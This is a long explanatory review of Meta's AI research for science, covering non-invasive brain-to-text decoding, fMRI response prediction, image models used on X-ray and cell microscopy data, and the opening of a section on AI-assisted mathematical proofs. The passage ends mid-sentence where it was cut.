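Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that active brain cells produce. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields from the same activity. Both can follow changes over thousandths of a second. The skull blurs the electrical signal but hardly affects the magnetic one, so MEG usually gives a clearer picture. But the brain's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so MEG scanners sit in shielded rooms, and most have sensors cooled with liquid helium.

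Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells have been active. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, even deep in the brain, but the blood takes about five seconds to respond fully. A listener can hear ten or more words in that time. Meta's paper *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) points out that each fMRI image reflects all the words from a window of several seconds. This makes it very hard to pick out single words, so Meta uses MEG to decode typing. It uses fMRI to predict where in the brain a response will occur.

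### Brain2Qwerty, version 1

For *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 healthy Spanish speakers in San Sebastián, all skilled typists. They recorded twenty with EEG and twenty with MEG, including five with both. Each recording lasted about an hour, for a total of 17.7 hours of EEG and 21.5 hours of MEG.

In each trial, a sentence of five to eight words appeared on a screen one word at a time. The volunteer then looked at a cross for 1.5 seconds and typed the sentence from memory, with no way to correct mistakes. Instead of the typed letters, the screen showed only a small square that turned slightly with every keystroke. This kept the volunteer's eyes from moving along a line of text, which would have added its own pattern to the recording.

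The software takes half a second of the recording around each key press, from 0.2 seconds before it to 0.3 seconds after. Each segment contains 7,650 numbers, 25 from each of the 306 MEG sensors. A convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the signal, uses these numbers to estimate which of 29 keys or groups of keys the volunteer meant to press. A transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, then revises all the estimates in a sentence together.

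The last stage is a simple language model, essentially a table of how often strings of up to nine characters occur in Spanish Wikipedia. For each possible next character *c*, the program adds up two scores:

score(*c*) = log *P*_brain(*c*) + α · log *P*_language(*c* | preceding characters)

*P*_brain comes from the two networks, and Lévy and colleagues set the weight α to 5. The program keeps the 30 best partial sentences, so later words can still change which earlier word it chooses.

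To score the result, the researchers count the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the output into the intended sentence:

character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + additions) / characters in the sentence

One of the sentences was EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks"), which has 31 characters including spaces. Before the language model stage, the output for one volunteer was EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO. Correcting it takes five substitutions, three in the second word and one each in the third and fifth, so the character error rate is 5/31, or 16 per cent. Three of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate is 60 per cent. The language model fixed all five characters, and the final output was the sentence the volunteer had meant to type, even though they had hit M instead of N and F instead of G.

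The character error rate averaged 32 per cent with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG. It ranged from 19 to 45 per cent among the MEG volunteers, and the best EEG volunteer had a rate of 61 per cent. The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026 has lower averages of 29 and 65 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

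Lévy and colleagues grouped similar sentences and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the model couldn't score well by recognising a sentence it had memorised. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the test of another system, NeuSpeech, was less strict and allowed the same sentences in both sets.

The networks handled rare words and letters poorly. Without the language model, the character error rate was 68 per cent for words missing from the training data, and the networks did no better than chance on Z, K and W, which are very rare in Spanish. A patient might well need those letters to spell a name.

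### Brain2Qwerty v2

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which used much longer recordings from fewer people. Nine healthy volunteers each spent ten hours in the MEG scanner and together typed about 22,000 sentences, this time in English. They heard each sentence instead of reading it.

The first version needed the exact time of each keypress. Version 2 decodes the characters from a continuous recording of the typing period, without the keypress times. DeepLearning.AI's *Text Without Typing* describes three steps. An encoder turns the signal into a string of characters. An "aligner" groups these into words and converts each word into the kind of numerical representation that a language model uses internally. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model that the team fine-tuned on this task,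 then uses the characters and the word representations to write a corrected sentence.

The average word error rate was 39 per cent, and the best participant's was 22 per cent. The Decoder reports that 28 per cent of this participant's sentences were perfect and 47 per cent had at most one wrong word. Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), describes the 47 per cent as "more than half".

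Meta also compared its 61 per cent word accuracy with 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods. The 8 per cent probably comes from an earlier fMRI study, for which The Decoder gives a word error rate of 92 to 94 per cent. If so, the comparison favours Meta, because fMRI blurs neighbouring words, while typing uses a separate finger movement for each letter. The first version's correction method is a better baseline. It had a word error rate of 43 per cent on the new recordings, so replacing its simple language model with a large one cut the error rate by only four percentage points.

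The extra data seem to have mattered more. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder's character error rate was roughly 50 per cent with 20 hours of training data and roughly 25 per cent with 90 hours. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, which means each doubling of the data reduces the error by about the same amount, in this case 11 or 12 percentage points. If that continued, the error would reach zero at about 400 hours, so the improvement must slow at some unknown point.

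### How much comes from the brain

A language model can make any decoder look better by guessing. The Decoder gives error rates for version 2 with three types of correction:

| Correction after the encoder | Character errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 55% |
| Simple language model, as in version 1 | 26% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

Most of the letters were right before any language model processed them, so the system is clearly getting a lot of information from the recording. Qwen3 improved word accuracy but reduced character accuracy. When the signal is weak, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with little connection to the right one. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs". A nurse would notice a garbled word and ask again, but would have no reason to question a sentence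 like that.

Decoders can also use the timing of words instead of brain activity. Meta's 2024 word decoder used a three-second window of MEG or EEG for each word a person heard or read, and processed all the windows in a sentence together. The windows overlap by an amount that shows how long each word lasted. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the recordings with a synthetic signal that contained no brain activity. The decoder's accuracy on the 50 most common words was 22.0 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent on real MEG. When they made it process each word separately, its accuracy on real MEG fell to 9.5 per cent.

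Brain2Qwerty's first version could have had a similar problem. Its volunteers typed a character about every 0.4 seconds on average, so the half-second windows often overlapped, and the transformer processed all the windows in a sentence together. But the convolutional network handled each window separately, so it couldn't compare them. Lévy and colleagues found that the convolutional network alone had an error rate of 52 per cent for correctly typed characters with MEG. A program that always guessed the most common character would be wrong 86 per cent of the time. Adding the transformer lowered the error rate to 38 per cent, and timing could account for part of that improvement.

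Version 2 avoids the issue by not using keystroke times. That also makes it more practical, since a decoder outside the laboratory has to find the timing in the brain signal itself. Finding it is difficult. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) tested networks that try to detect when a heard word begins. The networks detected 60.9 per cent of the true beginnings but correctly ruled out only 42.9 per cent of the moments when no word began.

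### From healthy typists to patients

Meta presents Brain2Qwerty as a step towards helping people who have lost the ability to communicate. So far it has worked only for healthy people who were actually typing. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) called this the deeper problem, since the people who need the system most can't type.

The signals seem to come mostly from movement. Lévy and colleagues found that the first version tended to confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard, and that its internal representations of the keys separated clearly into left-hand and right-hand groups. In a simpler analysis, their accuracy at telling which hand had moved peaked about 40 milliseconds after the key press. By then the recording may reflect the sensation of the finger hitting the key as well as the brain's command to move it. A paralysed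 person would have only the command, and it is unclear how accurate the decoding would be in that case.

With electrodes inside the brain, the command to move can be enough to decode typing, even without the movement itself. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People* describes a device that two people used to type by attempting finger movements on a QWERTY layout. One had ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and the other had a spinal cord injury. They typed at up to 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Training such a system doesn't require real keystrokes, because researchers can show the person a sentence and ask them to try to type it. In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal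 premotor cortex*, an implant user new to touch-typing improved noticeably at these attempts over successive sessions. Since version 2 of Brain2Qwerty doesn't need keystroke times, Meta could try the same approach with MEG.

A new patient would also need the decoder to work without days of training in a scanner. Pooling people's data reduces errors. In one comparison, *Text Without Typing* gives a median word error rate of 66.5 per cent for models trained on one person and 47.8 per cent for a model trained on all nine. But the model was tested on the same nine volunteers who supplied the training data, so this doesn't show how well the decoder would work for someone new.

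Current MEG scanners fill a room and require the user to keep their head fairly still. Newer magnetic sensors work at room temperature and could fit into a helmet, and The Decoder reports that version 2 did almost as well with half of its sensors. Meta called version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder lists real-time operation as still missing. The Next Web reported that the models produce nothing until the typing is finished.

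Typing implants are far more accurate than Brain2Qwerty v2. The Decoder puts their word error rate below 2 per cent, while Brain2Qwerty v2 gets about 40 per cent of words wrong. Implants have also been used outside the laboratory. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who has used a speech implant on his own almost every day, with a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words.

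Meta's statement that version 2 is "approaching" the accuracy of surgical methods is therefore too strong. There is still a good case for the research, because implants can cause bleeding and infection and are hard to maintain for years. A much less accurate system could be worth having for people who can't have surgery or don't want it, provided it works for them at all.

### TRIBE v2 and the noise ceiling

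TRIBE v2 predicts the fMRI response to a film, a sound recording or a text. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version, which won an international competition for predicting brain responses to films. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the new one. The researchers combined more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. They trained the model on 25 people with many hours of recordings each and kept the other 695 for testing.

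The model uses three existing networks, one each for video, audio and text, to convert what a person is seeing and hearing into lists of numbers twice a second. A transformer combines these lists over a 100-second window, and a final layer predicts activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain once per second. The software applies a five-second shift because blood flow in the brain responds slowly. The final layer normally has separate weights for each person, but the software replaces it with a shared layer in a tenth of training cases. Researchers can then use the shared layer to predict the response of an average person who wasn't in the training data.

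The score is the Pearson correlation *r* between predicted and measured activity, which is 1 for a perfect match in shape and 0 for no relationship. Even a perfect model can't reach 1, because every recording contains scanner noise, small head movements and stray thoughts that have nothing to do with the film. If *V*_film is the variance in the signal that comes from the film and *V*_noise is the rest, the highest possible correlation, known as the **noise ceiling**, is

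*r*_max = √(*V*_film / (*V*_film + *V*_noise))

For example, if the film accounts for a quarter of the variance, no model can score above 0.5. Averaging the recordings of *N* people divides the noise variance by about *N*, which raises this limit.

TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average brain recording of 176 people watching films, about twice that of the median person's own recording. D'Ascoli and colleagues call it striking that the model estimates the group response better than most individual recordings do. This is less surprising given that each recording contains one person's noise, which the prediction does not. If the noise is independent between people, a typical correlation of 0.2 implies that the shared response makes up about 4.5 per cent of the variance in one recording. The ceiling for predicting the average of 176 people is then a correlation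 of about 0.94, and TRIBE v2 reaches less than half of that. This is a rough guide, because the ceiling varies greatly between brain regions, but it suggests that there is a lot left to predict.

Researchers could use such a model to test an experiment before paying for scanner time. D'Ascoli and colleagues repeated several classic experiments with simulated responses. When they gave the model pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, the predicted activity was highest in the regions that neuroscientists already associate with each category.

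An independent check of TRIBE v2, Strawa's *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026), had more mixed results. The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, so objects on the left and right activate different cells. Strawa found no trace of this left–right map in the model's predictions. This was expected, because the model averages its video information over the whole picture, and d'Ascoli and colleagues had warned that this discards position. But Strawa also found no map of sound frequency in the hearing areas, which the averaging can't explain. The predictions for motion were much better. Of the 1 per cent of points that responded most strongly to moving dots, 22 per cent were in a small motion area that covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex. Strawa first ran the analysis on an artificial model with known maps and recovered them,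 so the method is unlikely to be the reason the maps were missing.

TRIBE v2 is therefore a reasonable tool for planning experiments about what people see or hear, but a poor one for studying where things appear or the pitch of sounds. More specialised models may also do better for experiments that involve only listening. *RABBiT* (2026), which presents a rival model for speech, reports better predictions than TRIBE v2's in visual regions when both models receive only sound.

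### NeuralSet

The data used to train these models, such as brain recordings, films and logs of key presses, come in different file formats and often have different clocks. Meta's NeuralSet software combines them into a form that an AI model can use.

The Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language's *DECOMEG* page, for example, offers the recordings from Brain2Qwerty's first version for download, with a few lines of code that use NeuralSet to turn them into a table. Each row is one event, such as a keystroke, a word or a sentence, with its start time and duration. A program can then cut out the half-second of MEG around each keystroke and pair it with the right letter. A timing error of even a tenth of a second at this stage could ruin a decoder, so shared code that others can inspect is useful even though it is not itself a scientific result.

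### How language develops in the brain

In May 2025, Meta and the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris presented a study of how the brain's response to speech changes with age. The participants were more than 40 people with epilepsy who had received electrodes inside the head as part of their treatment. Healthy children couldn't take part because the study used these electrodes. The participants listened to an audiobook while the team recorded from more than 7,000 electrodes in total.

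Children as young as two already had a broad range of responses to speech sounds. In older participants, the responses reflected increasingly complex features of language. The team then compared the recordings with wav2vec 2.0, an AI model that processes speech, and Llama 3.1, which processes text. During training, the models' internal activity became more similar to adult brain activity, in a sequence that resembled the children's development.

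The study is valuable mainly because recordings from inside the brains of two-year-olds are extremely rare. However, the participants all had epilepsy, which can affect how language develops, and doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons. The resemblance to AI models also doesn't show that children learn in the same way. Meta notes that a large language model needs about 1,000 times as many words as a person to learn language, so at least part of the process must be very different. The hospital's newer epilepsy project, which Meta featured in its November release, uses NeuralSet, Brain2Qwerty v2 and TRIBE v2.

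### Mental privacy

The idea of a company decoding brain activity alarms many people, especially when that company earns most of its money from targeted advertising. They worry that a method developed to help patients could later reveal thoughts that someone never chose to express.

Decoding people's inner speech is a plausible long-term concern. Jayalath and Parker Jones describe decoding heard speech as a stepping stone towards decoding inner monologues. This is already partly possible with fMRI. Physics World reported on a University of Texas at Austin decoder that reconstructs continuous language from brain scans. When participants silently imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*.

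One reply is that Brain2Qwerty depends mainly on the brain activity that accompanies finger movements, so there is little reason to think it could pick up a sentence that a volunteer thought about but didn't type. Another is that nobody can use it in secret, because volunteers had to sit in a shielded room and type for ten hours. The Texas group also found that its decoder worked poorly on people it hadn't been trained on, and that participants could block it by naming animals or counting in their heads.

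These replies are convincing for today's systems, but they depend partly on limitations that researchers are trying to remove. Wearable sensors would remove the need for a shielded scanner, and models trained on many people might need less data from each new one. Better decoders could also reveal more from the same recordings years later. The risk to the Basque center's volunteers is probably small, because they typed only sentences that the researchers gave them, and the center removed brain anatomy scans, eye-tracking data and videos before releasing its data. Recordings of private conversations would be riskier.

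A decoder can also harm someone by being wrong. An employer or court that took its output as evidence could mistake a fluent sentence invented by the language model for the person's own thought.

Control over the device is the most practical protection for patients. The man with the speech implant can switch on a "privacy mode" when he doesn't want it to record his data, and the researchers cannot analyse those periods.

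## Image models at work in laboratories

Laboratories outside Meta already use its image models, DINOv3 and SAM 3, on their own data, whereas its brain decoders have so far worked only in studies with volunteers. Meta trained both image models mainly on everyday images. Scientists have since adapted them to X-ray scans of plants, and have applied DINOv3's training method to microscope images of cells.

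### How DINOv3 learns without labels

DINO's training uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) cut two large crops and eight small ones from each image. The teacher processes only the large crops and the student processes both kinds, so the student often has to match the teacher's output for most of a picture after seeing only a small part of it. In a second exercise, the program hides some patches from the student, which has to match the teacher's output for them.

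The images came from a pool of about 17 billion taken from public Instagram posts. The team used the older DINOv2 model to group similar pictures, then sampled evenly from the groups so that popular subjects would not dominate. This left 1,689 million images, to which the team added some standard research collections and pictures that resembled them. In a shorter trial run, a model trained on the selected images identified species in photographs with 87.0 per cent accuracy, against 70.1 per cent for a model trained on the raw pool.

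Long training caused a problem that matters for scientific images. The model's description of the whole image kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps its descriptions of individual patches got worse. Patches that showed unrelated things started to get similar lists of numbers, which made it harder to tell where one object ended and another began. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a method they call Gram anchoring. They took an early version of the teacher, whose patch descriptions were still good, and added this term to the loss:

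*L*_Gram = ‖*X*_S *X*_Sᵀ − *X*_G *X*_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of *X*_S is the student's list for one patch, scaled to length 1, and *X*_G contains the early teacher's lists. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches, or 65,536 numbers for a crop with 256 patches. The student can change the lists as long as the similarities stay close to the early teacher's. The team added this term only at step one million, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000 steps.

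The full model has 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as DINOv2, but few laboratories need it. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate it. One of them, ViT-L, has 307 million parameters and comes close to the full model on many tasks, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation of image models on ultrasound scans. The next smaller model has 86 million parameters.

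Researchers usually test such a model by freezing its weights and training a small program on its output. If that program assigns every pixel to a category, the standard score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels that both the model and the expert marked / pixels that either of them marked

If a model and a human annotator each mark 100 pixels and agree on 90, the intersection over union (IoU) is 90/110, or 0.82. With its weights frozen, DINOv3 reached an average IoU of 0.63 on ADE20k, a difficult collection of everyday scenes, beating specialised systems whose weights had all been adjusted to the task. Siméoni and colleagues also used the method to train a separate model on satellite images, with similarly strong results.

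### How SAM 3 finds objects from a prompt

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outlines objects in images. A user can type a short phrase such as "striped cat", draw a box around an example or click on a single object. Given a phrase or an example, SAM 3 outlines every matching object in the image. Earlier versions outlined only one object per prompt.

An encoder first converts the image and the prompt into lists of numbers. A detector then proposes candidate objects, each with an outline and a score. The score for candidate *i* is a product:

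score(*i*) = *P*(concept is in the image) × *P*(candidate *i* matches | concept is in the image)

Someone might type "vessel" for a slice of plant tissue that contains none. A dark ring that closely resembles a vessel might get 0.9 for the second factor. If the first factor, which depends on the whole image, is 0.1, the ring's final score is 0.09. Carion and colleagues ignored every candidate below 0.5 in their main tests, so the ring would not appear. For video, a second component follows each outlined object from frame to frame.

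SAM 3 has roughly 850 million parameters. Unlike DINOv3, it needs outlines to learn from. Meta made these in a repeating cycle. The model proposed outlines, people and other AI models checked them, people corrected the failures, and the team retrained the model on the results. This produced 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases. Meta added 1.4 billion outlines that only AI models had checked.

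SAM 3 scored 54.1 on Meta's own benchmark. The best earlier model scored 24.6, and Carion and colleagues estimate that a person would score 72.8. The score combines the quality of a model's outlines with how reliably it recognises that an object is absent.

Results are much weaker on unusual images. On RF100-VL, which includes many specialised subjects, SAM 3 scored 15.2 out of 100 for finding objects without extra training and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples. Fine-tuning helps even with a familiar subject like tomatoes. *SYNTOM-SAM3*, which was fine-tuned on computer-generated plants, had an average IoU of 0.66 for fruit in real photographs, compared with 0.53 for the original model.

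### SYNAPS-I and the grapevine scans

The most detailed account of these models in laboratory use comes from SYNAPS-I, a project of five US national laboratories led by Lawrence Berkeley. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy, which the White House launched in late 2025 to speed up science with AI. The project covers seven facilities where scientists study samples with intense beams of X-rays or neutrons. According to Meta, upgraded detectors at these facilities now take 100,000 images per second, up from one every six seconds.

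People can't analyse images nearly that fast. In micro-CT, a scanner takes X-ray images of a sample from many angles, and software combines them into a three-dimensional volume of grey cross-sections. Before anyone can measure a structure in the volume, someone has to mark which pixels belong to it, a step called segmentation. A battery material can contain millions of grains and particles, according to Berkeley Lab's *how a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026). In that article, project lead Alexander Hexemer said segmentation models for everyday objects "don't work well for scientific data".

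The team's test case was the grapevine petiole, the stalk that connects a leaf to the stem. Water travels through the petiole in narrow tubes called xylem vessels. During a drought, air can enter a vessel and block it. Researchers can scan a petiole repeatedly as it dries to see which vessels fail and in what order.

Chong, Abramov and colleagues (2026) confirmed Hexemer's point in *AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes*. SAM 3 failed on the petiole scans until they fine-tuned it on labelled examples. Even then, it confused water-filled vessels with phloem fibres, a supporting tissue that looks very similar in the scans.

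They solved this problem with DINOv3. The team added a module that assigns every pixel to a type of tissue, fine-tuned the combination and called it DINOv3-Seg. SAM 3 outlines individual vessels while DINOv3-Seg maps the tissues in the same volume. A final step uses the tissue map to remove misplaced outlines. Because this step can't restore missing vessels, the team chose a version of SAM 3 that marks too many objects over one that misses some.

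Meta reported that the whole process takes about 15 minutes on 300 Nvidia A100 chips, compared with a month of expert work for each time step. The laboratories' own measurements make this speed believable. In 60 runs on 15 scans at each of two computing centres, the average times for data transfer, reconstruction, segmentation and the final step add up to about nine minutes. The centre in Berkeley used 160 A100s and the one at Argonne National Laboratory used 32. Argonne was faster on several of the smaller scans and Berkeley on the largest. The times given by Meta and in the paper's title may be longer because they include the scan itself or the wait for a free computer.

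A laboratory that can wait an hour would need much less hardware. On one 9.4-gigabyte scan, the SAM 3 stage took 59 minutes with four chips and six minutes with 128. The faster run used 12.7 chip-hours and the slower one used 3.9.

Meta also wrote that scientists can now study these processes "at the speed of data acquisition itself". This is a slight exaggeration. TomoBank's *Grapevine Petiole*, a page in a public archive of scans, offers 14 of the petiole scans, with each scan's time in its file name. They are about six minutes apart on average. With a 15-minute delay, the scientists would have started two more scans before they saw the first result. But the two drying sequences lasted 33 and 39 minutes, so the result would still arrive in time to change the rest of the experiment. At a month per scan, one expert would need more than a year to label all 14 by hand.

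### How accurate the outlines are

Meta gave no accuracy figures, but Chong and colleagues reported an average IoU of 0.82 for the best version of DINOv3-Seg across six classes of tissue and background. When it also had to separate water-filled vessels from dry ones, which is the point of a drought study, its average was 0.80. This version was first trained on street scenes, which raised the two scores by 0.01 and 0.03 respectively.

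A model scores an IoU of about 0.82 if it and an expert each mark 100 pixels and 90 of those pixels are the same. That is probably accurate enough for counting blocked vessels, but it may be too rough for estimating how much water the plant can move. Flow through a narrow tube increases with the square of its cross-sectional area, so an outline whose area is 10 per cent too large overstates the flow by 21 per cent.

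On the same test, SAM 3 scored about 0.07, and two other general segmentation models scored below 0.06. These low scores show that a general model is unlikely to give a laboratory useful results straight after download. The scores are a poor guide to which model is best, because the table lists only DINOv3-Seg as fine-tuned.

It is also unclear how well the pipeline would work on another plant. TomoBank's scans come from only two petioles, with expert labels for 42 cross-sections. If slices from the same petiole were in both the training set and the test set, the scores could be too high. The scores also apply only to DINOv3-Seg, and the pipeline's final output could be better or worse.

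The baseline of a "month" of expert work is a rough estimate of how long it would have taken to label a scan by hand. The new method still requires some of that labour, because experts had to label the training examples and a careful scientist will check at least some of the output. A better comparison would have two experts label the same volume independently and record their hours. The difference between their outlines would show how much accuracy anyone can reasonably expect.

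About 60 researchers are working on SYNAPS-I, and they have run the models repeatedly on real scans inside the government's secure systems. There is strong evidence that the pipeline is fast and reasonable evidence that it is accurate for one kind of plant tissue, but its benefit to science has not yet been shown. Meta wrote only that the work could inform the development of drought-resistant crops. The demonstration used X-rays, so it is not evidence that the method works on neutron images.

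### Adapting DINO to cells

Cell biologists often attach fluorescent dyes to different parts of a cell and photograph each dye separately. Each photograph is called a channel. An ordinary colour picture always has the same three channels (red, green and blue), but a microscope image may have two or five, and what each one shows depends on the experiment.

Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-DINO*, applied the training method of DINOv2 to cell images. In one test, the model had to identify where in the cell a protein is, using images from the Human Protein Atlas. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On images of single cells, Cell-DINO scored 78.5 out of 100, while SimCLR and MAE, two other self-supervised methods trained on the same images, scored 65.2 and 58.2. On images of groups of cells, Cell-DINO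 led SimCLR by less than three points, and it was slightly worse than both other methods at recognising the type of cell.

The most useful result for a small laboratory is that Cell-DINO, with only 1 per cent of the labels, did 70 per cent better than a network trained on labels alone. However, Moutakanni and colleagues left out refinements that might have helped that network. Two public competitions on the protein images provided a tougher comparison, and Cell-DINO would have ranked in the top 9 and 12 per cent of entries. It scored 0.014 points below a leading entry in one competition and 0.077 below in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moutakanni and colleagues call both differences negligible, but 0.077 is more than half of Cell-DINO's lead over SimCLR on single cells.

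Cell-DINO was also better than its rivals at identifying how a drug acts on cells, scoring 7.7 out of 100 compared with 6.8 for SimCLR, but these scores are far too low to guide the choice of a drug.

Each Cell-DINO model works only with the set of channels it was trained on. DINO-BoC (short for "bag of channels") removes this limit. In *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning*, De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained it on 7.7 million images from several collections, showing it one randomly chosen channel at a time. To describe an image with five channels, the model turns each channel separately into a list of numbers and joins the five lists end to end.

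The obvious objection is that the model receives no information about how the channels relate to each other. De Lorenci and colleagues compared the model with Channel-ViT, which processes all the channels together, and with specialised models that they trained on one collection each.

| Test (higher is better) | Specialised model | Channel-ViT | DINO-BoC | DINO-BoC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
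| Location of a protein | 65.0 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Type of cell | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Stage of cell division | 82.3 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| Treatment the cells received | 44.3 | 39.4 | 45.2 | 62.2 |

The last row is the most impressive because DINO-BoC had not trained on that collection of images, yet it did slightly better than the model that had. It also beat Microsnoop, an earlier model that processes channels separately, by 83.1 to 75.9 on images of yeast.

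The objection does hold for proteins. To tell whether a protein is inside the nucleus, a model has to compare the protein's channel with the nucleus's. On harder tests, with cell types or locations missing from the training labels, De Lorenci and colleagues gave each image the label of its closest match. DINO-BoC averaged 43.0 on the protein tests, while HyperNet, a model trained with labels, averaged 67.1. A simple classifier that could combine the channels' lists raised DINO-BoC to 74.9, but HyperNet also improved, to 82.9. A laboratory interested in protein location might therefore do better with a specialised model if it has enough images to train one. *Cell-DINO*'s supplement similarly recommends the existing Cell-DINO models if the number of channels matches and DINO-BoC if it doesn't.

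FINO, a third method, uses metadata, the facts that a laboratory records about each image. It trains the model to keep informative differences between images and suppress misleading ones. Its developers tested it on cell, satellite, wildlife and medical images, and reported better results than standard adaptation methods that use no labels.

### Rare diseases at Columbia

Wolfgang Pernice's group at Columbia uses all three methods to study rare diseases. Meta explained in its November release that with conventional software, researchers have to decide in advance what to measure. If they choose the size of the nucleus, for example, they might miss a change in the shape of the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. This is a serious problem when few people have studied the disease.

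With a model like DINO-BoC, a laboratory can compare cells from patients and healthy people before it knows which change to look for. It can photograph the cells, turn every image into a list of numbers and look for consistent differences between the two groups. The researchers can then work out which change in the cells is responsible. They could also test whether a drug makes the patients' cells look more like healthy ones.

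Meta's release doesn't name a disease, give the number of patients or report any findings from the project. Most of the published tests used standard laboratory cells, such as cancer cell lines, which are easier to grow and far more uniform than cells from different patients. Pernice also co-wrote the Cell-DINO and DINO-BoC papers. His use of the models shows that he believes in them, but adoption by a group that had no part in building them would be better evidence that they are useful.

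### Batch effects

Meta called the models' descriptions of cells "unbiased". They are unbiased in the sense that nobody chose the features in advance, but the models can still pick up differences that have nothing to do with biology, which biologists call **batch effects**. Cells stained on Tuesday may come out brighter than those stained on Monday because the dye was fresher. A new microscope lamp or a warmer incubator can also change how cells look.

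Differences between imaging sessions could easily ruin a study of a rare disease. If a laboratory photographed all its patients' cells on Monday and all the healthy cells on Tuesday, a model could separate the two groups perfectly by brightness without learning anything about the disease. Testing it on images held back from the same two days wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Self-supervised training can make this worse. All crops from one image share the same dye, lamp and day, so the student can use these to match the teacher. Developers often vary the brightness or contrast of the crops to discourage this, but according to the review *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), such changes generally do little against batch effects.

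Moutakanni and colleagues found that Cell-DINO grouped images from five drug and gene studies by which of two cell lines they showed. But each study had used only one of the cell lines, so the grouping could partly reflect differences between the studies' methods rather than between the cells.

One remedy is to correct the numbers after the model has produced them. Moutakanni and colleagues used a method called sphering on one of their drug datasets. In its usual form, it relies on untreated control cells:

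*x*′ = Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the model's list for a sample, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the lists for the controls. Since the controls all received the same treatment, their differences can't be due to a drug. Sphering shrinks those differences, which makes others easier to see. It works less well for patients, because healthy people's cells also differ for genetic reasons, and some of that variation may matter for the disease.

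Another remedy is to give the student and teacher cells that had the same treatment but come from different batches during training, so that features specific to one batch no longer help the model match their outputs. *A self-supervised machine learning pipeline for extracting information from live cell images* describes a DINO model trained with a loss of this kind. Set-DINO, from *Weakly Supervised Set-Consistency Learning Improves Morphological Profiling of Single-Cell Images* (2024), compares groups of cells that had the same gene altered, which averages out some of the differences between individual cells.

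The Set-DINO paper also gives a reason not to judge a model by its batch-effect scores alone. A standard DINO model with corrected inputs had low scores, which is desirable, but repeats of the same experiment didn't resemble each other much in its output either. The model may have been responding to something else, such as where the cells were in their dish. A useful model has to ignore the batch and still recognise the same treatment when it is repeated. *ViTally Consistent*, a paper by the developers of a much larger cell model with 1.9 billion parameters, tests for this kind of consistency.

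*MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for cell-image models, also tests an untrained network as a check. If the untrained network does nearly as well as trained ones, the test is probably too easy to show that a model has learned any biology.

The most convincing test for the Columbia project would use batches of cells left out of training, preferably from a hospital whose samples were also left out. Each batch would need to contain cells from both patients and healthy people. This is difficult with rare diseases because patients are few and their samples often arrive one at a time from different places. If all the patients' cells came from one hospital and all the healthy cells from another, no correction could reliably separate the effects of the disease from those of the hospital, and the laboratory would have to collect new samples.

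## Mathematical proofs written with Muse Spark

Five of the six Muse Spark papers that Meta presented in October 2026 answer previously open questions. A mathematical proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, whereas testing a finding about cells may require new samples.

The mathematicians used the hosted versions 1.1 and 1.2 of Muse Spark in "Thinking Mode", without specially built research software. Under Meta's rules, one team worked out the arguments with the model, and a separate group of mathematicians reviewed them. Each paper marks which passages were drafted mainly by researchers and which by the AI. These labels are useful, but they only show who wrote the words. If a mathematician had an idea and asked Muse Spark to write it up, the passage would presumably count as the AI's.

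### Ellipsoids through random points

Aykut Arslan's paper is about fitting a smooth shape exactly through random points. In two dimensions, the shape is an ellipse centred on a fixed point:

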